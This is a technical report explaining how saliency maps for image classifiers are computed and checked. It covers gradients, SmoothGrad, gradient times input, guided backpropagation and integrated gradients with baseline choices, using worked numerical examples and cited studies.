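# Checking saliency maps and representation geometry in vision models

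## What a saliency map says about an image classifier

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its part in one output of a model. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image, with the highest scores in the warmest colours. (In the study of human vision, the term means a map of where people look.) *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers and doctors use such maps to check whether a model has learned something undesirable from its training data, and how some scientists hope to discover new associations with them. Much of the confusion about whether a map is "right" comes from the lack of an agreed purpose. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on what the maps are for or which of a user's questions they address.

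### From pixels to logits

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the common 8-bit format, in which a grey pixel holds one value from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. A convolutional layer slides the same small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that layer's representation of the image.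 Training adjusts the weights until the final scores fit the labels of the training images.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced gradient saliency maps for deep classifiers of this kind. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and it ended in 1,000 scores, one for each class in a collection of 1.2 million training photographs from ImageNet. Such a score, before any conversion to a probability, is a logit. The softmax formula does the conversion. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

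$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. The probability of one class thus depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose a model knows only cats and dogs, and gives a photograph a cat logit of 3 and a dog logit of 1. The probability of "cat" is 88%. If someone blurs a patch of the photograph and the dog logit drops to −1 while the cat logit stays at 3, the probability of "cat" rises to 98%, though the evidence for a cat is exactly what it was. Simonyan and colleagues met this problem when they searched for images that maximise a class. The search could succeed by pushing the other classes down, so they maximised the logit instead. Maps usually concern the logit too, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, define the task that way. The choice has a cost. A map for the "husky" logit does not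 show why the model preferred "husky" to "Shih-tzu", which is often what the user wanted to know.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. In a deep network the slopes differ from image to image, but close to any one image a linear function approximates the logit well. The weights of that function are the gradient, and they are the basis of the map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed. Where a slope is large, a small change to the pixel changes the logit a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, but the calculus doesn't guarantee it.

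### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

A model with two pixels is enough to separate three things that people take a map to show. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the output be

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$$

Take the image with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, for which the output is −0.4.

Sensitivity is how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, and brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. Because the model is linear, the gradient is (2, −1) at every image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) points out that a gradient, strictly speaking, describes the local variation of the function and does not explain what led the classifier to its decision.

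A pixel's contribution is how much it changed the output compared with a reference image, called the baseline. With a black baseline, the first pixel contributed 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the second contributed −0.8. The second pixel's contribution is larger in magnitude, even though the output is less sensitive to that pixel. With a white baseline, both contributions change sign.

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
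|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution, black baseline | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Contribution, white baseline | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The contributions in each row add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The total is −0.4 − 0 = −0.4 for black and −0.4 − 1 = −1.4 for white. Both rows are correct, and they differ because they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey list "Compared to what?" among the choices hidden inside these methods and conclude that no method of this family is free of assumptions.

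*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same distinction with money. In its example, someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the amount put into a first investment plus 10 times the amount put into a second. An extra dollar adds $10 to the final sum if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to invest next, but explaining where the final sum came from requires the contributions.

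Reliance is how much the output changes when a feature is different or absent, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether a model "uses" something. A feature is rarely one pixel, and may be a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels in some images and is missing from the rest. The map for an image without the watermark won't show one, however heavily the model relies on watermarks in other images. Similarly, if the second pixel in the two-pixel model is black, its contribution against a black baseline is zero even though its weight is −1.

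There is a worse difficulty, and it concerns the word "uses" itself. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a two-input example that fits the model above after a change of scale. Suppose the first pixel records half the sum of a signal $s$ and some stray light $d$, while the second records the stray light alone:

$$x_1 = \frac{s + d}{2}, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2x_1 - x_2 = s$$

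The output recovers the signal exactly. The second pixel carries no information about the class and serves only to cancel the noise in the first. Two sensible experiments give opposite results on whether the model relies on the second pixel. Changing that pixel alone changes the output, but changing the stray light in the scene changes both pixels together and leaves the output the same.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest lighting and weather as likely suppressors in photographs, and they argue that these cases raise doubts about the very notion of a model "using a feature". Gradients, integrated gradients and several other popular methods all give suppressors a score. This is a serious objection to reading a marked region as evidence about a disease, since the region may have no connection with the disease. It matters less to someone who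 only wants to know which changes to the input would affect the output. In both cases, anyone who claims that a model relies on an input has to state what was changed and what was held fixed.

### Faithful and plausible

A saliency map is faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it marks what a person expects to matter. A map can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised the distinction in 2020, according to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026).

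The best-known faithful but implausible map comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues. They examined an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors and trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses very well, but its map for a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The map looked absurd, but it correctly showed that the classifier was relying on the tag. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a neural network tuned on the same photographs, and that network's map highlighted the horse and rider.

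The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for an incidental reason. Newer classifiers use shortcuts too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used ImageNet network that recognises cartons by the Chinese watermarks on the pictures. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes that every architecture compared still predicts from the background nearly 100% of the time when the object is hidden. One possible example is the bearskin, the tall fur cap of ceremonial guards, which the classifiers seem able to predict from the military uniforms alone. A saliency map that highlighted only the cap would look right but leave out this evidence.

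A plausible but unfaithful map is more dangerous than an implausible one because nothing about it looks suspicious. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, showed how easily such maps can arise. They pasted small pictures of garments onto photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture, each matched to the garment's class more often than chance. Then they trained classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed the gradient map onto the garment. The share of the map's score on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points on average. It should have risen much more if the models had come to rely correspondingly less on the shortcut.

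Training on garments with everything else masked out improved the maps less but improved the models more, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. Some of the untouched models had highly faithful maps that marked the coloured square, because they used the square. The images are small and synthetic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to X-rays. The result still rules out the common inference that a model now uses the object because its map moved onto the object.

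### Why looking is not enough

Most people judge a saliency map by how plausible it looks. Ancona and colleagues warned in 2017 that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis on hearing that it was based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist had identified as cancerous. But changing that patch may hardly affect the prediction. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) raises this risk for heatmaps on lesions in breast MRI.

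An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. It has no training data, no classes and no access to any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and some of the maps look strikingly similar to it. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient map, and its variants. A viewer who already knows that the model answered "bird" can mistake the edge detector's outline of a bird for the reason behind that answer, even though the detector would produce the same outline if the viewer were looking for evidence of "corn" in the same photograph.

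Part of the resemblance has a mechanical cause. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that has a single filter and sums that filter's positive outputs. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's outputs around that pixel are above zero. That pattern is the same across a plain sky, so the map is flat there, but it changes at the edge of a wing, which produces an edge in the map. They only conjectured that the same holds for deep networks.

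This doesn't prove that a map full of edges is wrong. A model may well use outlines, in which case a faithful map will look like a line drawing. But a useless map can look the same, so the same researchers then randomised the model itself to see whether the map changed.

Showing the maps to more people doesn't help much either. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. Some saw saliency maps, while others saw a different kind of explanation or none. Among participants who were not warned about a possible shortcut, no type of explanation was effective for detecting one. Saliency maps also did not reliably help participants who were warned.

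Experts also overlook evidence in saliency maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed that their neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the border of the image. They found this only when a program sorted many maps into groups.

### The order of the checks

A saliency map concerns one image and one output. Representation geometry describes the distances, angles and directions among a model's internal representations of many images. It can show, for example, whether the representations of watermarked images lie apart from the rest.

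This report first explains how to compute gradient maps, integrated gradients with their baseline, and maps from a network's inner layers, because checking a map requires knowing how to compute it. The randomisation test comes next. If a map stays the same when the model's weights are made random, it gives no information about the trained model and needs no further testing. Maps that pass are then put through the deletion test, which removes the marked pixels and records what happens to the output. The report then covers tests on models with planted features, where the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand, and tests of whether a map stays stable under small changes. After that, it explains representation geometry and how to check it, compares geometry with saliency maps, and then presents a worked case on mammograms.

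## Computing gradient maps

The cheapest saliency maps come from backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust a network's weights. It starts from one output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The network needs no retraining, and one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel at once. For an image $x_0$ and a class $c$ with logit $S_c$, the raw gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues is

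$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|_{x = x_0}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ runs over the three colour channels.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used gradient maps to locate objects with a network trained only on class labels. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the brightest pixels of each map served as seeds for a colour-based segmentation. With five guesses allowed, the resulting boxes were wrong for 46.4% of images, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to class labels. The maps did show where objects were, but only roughly.

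### Why gradients show edges

The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU. Its slope is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when the input is negative. On the backward pass, each ReLU therefore either lets the signal through unchanged or blocks it.

These gates account for the edges in the maps of the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. If $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the output of a 3 × 3 filter $w$ at one pixel of a grey image $x$, the network computes

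$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\ (w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Each pixel away from the border enters nine filter outputs, each time with a different weight. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the gate is open and 0 where it is shut. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The pixel's own brightness has dropped out, which leaves only the gates.

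A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the filter output at each pixel be twice the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus twice the right neighbour. Brightness is 1 up to the fifth pixel and 5 from the sixth onwards.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gate | open | open | shut | shut | open | open |
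| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat regions, even though one is five times as bright as the other. It differs from 1 only within two pixels of the edge. If the brightness fell from 5 to 1 instead, no gate would shut and the gradient would be 1 everywhere, so detecting that edge requires a second filter with the weights reversed.

The gradient map of an untrained filter can show an outline. The gradient is correct, since the filter's output does respond differently to changes near an edge. An outline in a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that training taught the model to use the outline.

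### Which output, which sign, which colours

The map can start from the logit or from the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of the probability $P_c$, which one can rearrange as

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

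*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a map computed from an inner layer. A probability map therefore compares the logit map of one class with those of the other classes, and gives the most likely of those classes the most weight.

The gradient of the class probability $P_c$ shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the whole map carries the factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is about 0.1 for logits of 3 and 1 but less than 0.00002 for logits of 12 and 1. Rescaling a single map for display hides this, but in an average over many images, the ones the model was unsure about will dominate.

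Logit maps can also change when the model's predictions do not, because adding the same quantity $t(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $t$ to every logit map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered in this way, with $t$ tied to one corner of an inner layer. Its logit-based Grad-CAM heatmaps for a soccer ball were badly distorted, while the probability-based ones stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas point out that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks that differ in this way.

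Probabilities are generally favoured over logits, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that neither was consistently better for gradient maps, although logits located the relevant region better. To explain why "husky" beat "Shih-tzu", one can take the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Any quantity $t$ common to both logits cancels, and the gradient doesn't shrink just because the model is confident.

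A signed map shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the logit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet. They reasoned that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". The 2024 benchmark also favours absolute values for gradient maps. However, taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a bright pixel in such a map is not necessarily evidence for the class.

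Pooling over colours can also hide information. Suppose a pixel's slopes are +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. The largest absolute value is 3, but the signed sum is 0 because it measures the response to brightening all three channels equally, and this model responds to redness. A few pixels often have slopes far above the rest, which makes everything else look black on the colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this.

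### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps mostly look like scattered noise, somewhat denser on the object. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph very slightly in a series of small steps. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel varied widely across the series.

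A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that correlations between gradients fall as $1/2^L$ in plain feedforward ReLU networks with $L$ layers. At ten layers, $1/2^L$ is about a thousandth, and the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise.

Max-pooling causes some of the grain. A max-pooling layer shrinks a representation by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so only that number's position receives any gradient in the backward pass, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured a jump in fine-grained pattern at the max-pooling steps of ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, and found a similar trend in an untrained copy, so the model cannot have learned that part of the grain.

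Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, doubt that the graininess of gradient maps should be called noise. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On average, networks with gentler bends produced smoother maps on all three image datasets. They conclude that a grainy map reflects the network's actual reliance on fine detail, and that a smoothed map explains a different function from the one the network computes.

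These findings conflict less than they seem to. The slopes are exact, so the grain accurately shows how the logit responds to vanishingly small changes. But Muzellec and colleagues have evidence that much of it doesn't matter for larger changes, since a gradient stripped of its finest detail predicted the outputs for perturbed images almost as well as the full one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes another remedy for it.

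SmoothGrad, the standard remedy, adds random noise to the image $N$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With enough copies, this average is the gradient of the model's mean output over noisy versions of the image. Sarpong and Commey show that this no longer holds if the user takes absolute values before averaging, because the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Averaging first and then taking absolute values gives an absolute map with a clear meaning.

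Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They based this recommendation on how the maps looked, since there was no ground truth to compare them with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses nearly the same settings eight years later.

That is a shaky basis, for a reason that Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, work out. Think of the output as a curve that wiggles as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient amplifies fast wiggles, while averaging over noise damps them. If the user squares the gradients before averaging, a wiggle of frequency $\omega$ gets the weight

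$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

This weight peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that changing only $\sigma$ can produce contradictory maps. Tuning $\sigma$ until the map highlights the object selects for plausibility. Mehrpanah et al. prefer to average squared gradients because positive and negative slopes can cancel in a plain average, but squaring discards the sign, and the result is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model.

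The noise also pushes dark and bright pixels outside the valid range. For a fully black or white pixel, this happens in half of the copies, and such values never occurred in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that these samples add further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists other variants that perturb the weights instead of the image or take the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.

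### Saturation

Noise at least leaves something on the map. Saturation can leave it blank. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes

$$f(x) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Suppose a model's output for a class is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, so either pixel can provide sufficient evidence alone. When both pixels are 1, their sum is 2, and a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0 and the map is blank, even though the output would be 0 if both pixels were black. Setting just one pixel to 0 doesn't reveal its role either, because the other still suffices. When both pixels are 0.3, the output is only 0.6 but both gradients are 1, so the map is stronger even though there is less evidence for the class.

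SmoothGrad hardly helps. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the sum of the two noisy pixels falls below 1 in about one copy out of 5,000, so a map from 50 copies will almost certainly be blank too. Integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image, work better.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

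The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used the product to improve on raw gradient maps in *Not Just A Black Box*. The product estimates how much the output would drop if a pixel were set to zero, so it is meant to measure contribution rather than sensitivity. For the earlier two-pixel linear model, it gives the exact contributions relative to a black baseline, 0.4 and −0.8.

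Outside linear models, the estimate can be far off. It stays at zero in the saturation example, since 1 × 0 = 0. Another case from the 2017 paper is a ReLU whose output is zero until its input exceeds 10. The product is 0 just below that threshold and slightly more than 10 just above it, where the output is still nearly zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the image also makes the image itself visible in the map. An edge between black and white in the image appears in the product even if the gradient is the same on both sides. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the image but replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the product, especially when most pixels were zero. The sharp detail that makes these maps attractive may therefore come from the image rather than the gradient.

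If black is stored as 0, multiplying the gradient by the input gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but the product can never highlight the ball. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, receive images from which the software has subtracted the average training image. Zero then stands for the average colour, and pixels of that colour score zero instead. Readers therefore need to know which colour zero represents to interpret the map.

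Layer-wise relevance propagation looks like a different idea. It starts with the output as a stock of "relevance" and passes it down, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit supplied. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation aims to divide the whole output among the input pixels. A common version adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to keep the denominator away from zero. However, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar and colleagues) proves that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks. If the denominator includes the unit's bias, it equals that unit's activation and cancels against the numerator one layer up. This leaves the pixel's value times the product of the weights along each path of active units, and these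 products sum to the gradient. The basic rule therefore has the same faults as gradient times input. Other rules, such as one that gives extra weight to positive contributions, avoid this equivalence but require additional choices.

### Guided backpropagation

The sharpest maps come from tampering with the gates. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max-pooling and wanted to see which image patterns excited its higher layers. An existing technique, the deconvolutional network, gave them no recognisable pictures there. It ignores whether a gate was open on the forward pass and blocks negative signals on the way back. They combined its rule with the ordinary one. If a ReLU had input $z$ and the signal $g$ reaches it from above, guided backpropagation passes down

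$$\mathbf{1}[z > 0]\ \mathbf{1}[g > 0]\ g$$

where each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| ReLU input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. It no longer gives the slope of any output the network computes, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that it cannot identify negative influences. For example, the two-pixel model can be written with ReLUs as $\max(0, 2x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$. At (0.2, 0.8) the gradient is still (2, −1), but the signal reaching the second ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation returns (2, 0), erasing the pixel that contributed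 more to the output.

Discarding inhibition is reasonable for the original purpose, which was to picture what excites a unit. But when the picture is used to explain a classifier's answer, it leaves out the evidence against that answer. The randomisation test also shows that these clean pictures depend very little on the network's weights.

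## Computing integrated gradients and choosing the baseline

Even where saturation leaves the gradient map blank, the slopes may be steep for a darker version of the same picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the image $x$. With integrated gradients, the score of pixel $i$ is

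$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the image. The integral is the average gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixel along this path, and the factor in front is the pixel's value in the image minus its value in the baseline.

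### The algorithm

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Divide the line into $m$ equal steps and take the image at the middle of each, at $\alpha = (k - \tfrac{1}{2})/m$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Compute the gradient at each of these images and average the results pixel by pixel.
4. Multiply each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline.
5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. If the gap is large, increase $m$ and start again.

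Four steps are enough to compute integrated gradients for the saturated function from the last section, $f(x) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1).

| $\alpha$ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Slope for each pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.5 and each pixel's value changes by 1, so each pixel gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which equals the change in the output. The plain gradient gave both pixels a score of zero.

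The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues published uses the gradient at the end of each step instead of the middle. With four steps, one of the points then falls on the kink at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the software returns a slope of 0 there, each pixel gets 0.25 and the total is only 0.5. The check in step 5 would catch this error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. Each step requires one backward pass, so a map takes as much computation as 20 to 300 gradient maps.

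For a linear model with weights $w$, the slope is the same everywhere and a single step suffices:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot w$$

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) gives $(x - x') \odot w/2$ for this case. The factor of 1/2 is an error caused by an extra $\alpha$ inside the integral. With it, the scores would add up to half the change in the output, violating completeness. The paper's experimental results do not depend on the error.

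### What the axioms guarantee

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

The guarantee applies only to the sum of all the pixels' scores. In the example above, each pixel scores 0.5, but blackening either one alone leaves the output at 1. The total is also usually lost when the scores are displayed, because although adding up the three colour channels preserves it, taking absolute values or capping the brightest pixels does not.

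Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they saw no experiment that could distinguish a faulty map from a faulty model. Their two main axioms are sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel gets a nonzero score. Gradients violate this whenever the output saturates. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map, even if their layers are arranged differently. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation violate this axiom.

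Many methods meet these requirements, since the slopes can be added up along a curve as well as a straight line. For the saturated function, a path that fully brightens the first pixel before changing the second gives scores of (1, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1). Both sets of scores are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it gives equal scores to pixels that play identical roles, and they claimed that no other path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four corrected versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method within a class that satisfies a different set of axioms.

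The choice of those axioms is partly a matter of taste. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole score to the first pixel because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each pixel's contribution over every order of switching the pixels on, gives each pixel one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

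The axioms don't determine which baseline to use. They all hold whether the baseline is a black image, a white image or an arbitrary photograph, and the check in step 5 will pass for any of these if $m$ is large enough.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class and shows no sign of any object. They use a black image and mention random noise as an alternative. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, traces of the microscope would appear in the map for an elephant.

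A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, just as gradient times input does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the whale. In the article's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but scores zero against a baseline of zero. A baseline of another colour gives pixels of that colour a score of zero instead.

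| Baseline | Main drawback | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour score zero | None |
| For each pixel, the extreme value farthest from it | The baseline contains a silhouette of the image | None |
| Blurred copy of the image | Flat areas score little and fine detail scores a lot | One blur |
| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise score near zero | None |
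| Average over many baselines | Someone must choose which baselines to average | More gradients or a noisier estimate |

The farthest-value baseline has no blind spot, but it no longer represents missing information, because the object is still recognisable in it. A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing information. But blurring hardly changes pixels that look like their neighbours, so the inside of a large black whale still gets almost no attribution.

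Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the accidental matches. The expected gradients method does this with little compute by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the line for every gradient, often taking the baselines from the training images. Averaging doesn't fully remove the blind spot, because in a linear model the average map is the same as the map from the average baseline, so a pixel of exactly average brightness still scores zero. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method also often overrates irrelevant background.

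The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, computed integrated gradients for 500 ImageNet images with three baselines. To score each map, they added pixels to an image in the order the map gave, then removed them in the same order. The score is the model's average confidence during addition minus its average confidence during removal, so higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. Many comparisons use a black baseline by default, so they may understate how well the method can do.

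The baseline also affects what the sign of a score means. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to compute a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But these signs are relative to black, and a white baseline could reverse them, as it did for the two-pixel linear model. The conclusion would be safer if it also held with a white baseline.

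### Changing the path

The straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through dim versions of the photograph, with the object and the finest texture appearing at the same rate. In the example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the model's output rises steeply at small values of $\alpha$ and then flattens, after which the remaining steps add little except noisy gradients. Most recent work on integrated gradients is about finding a better path.

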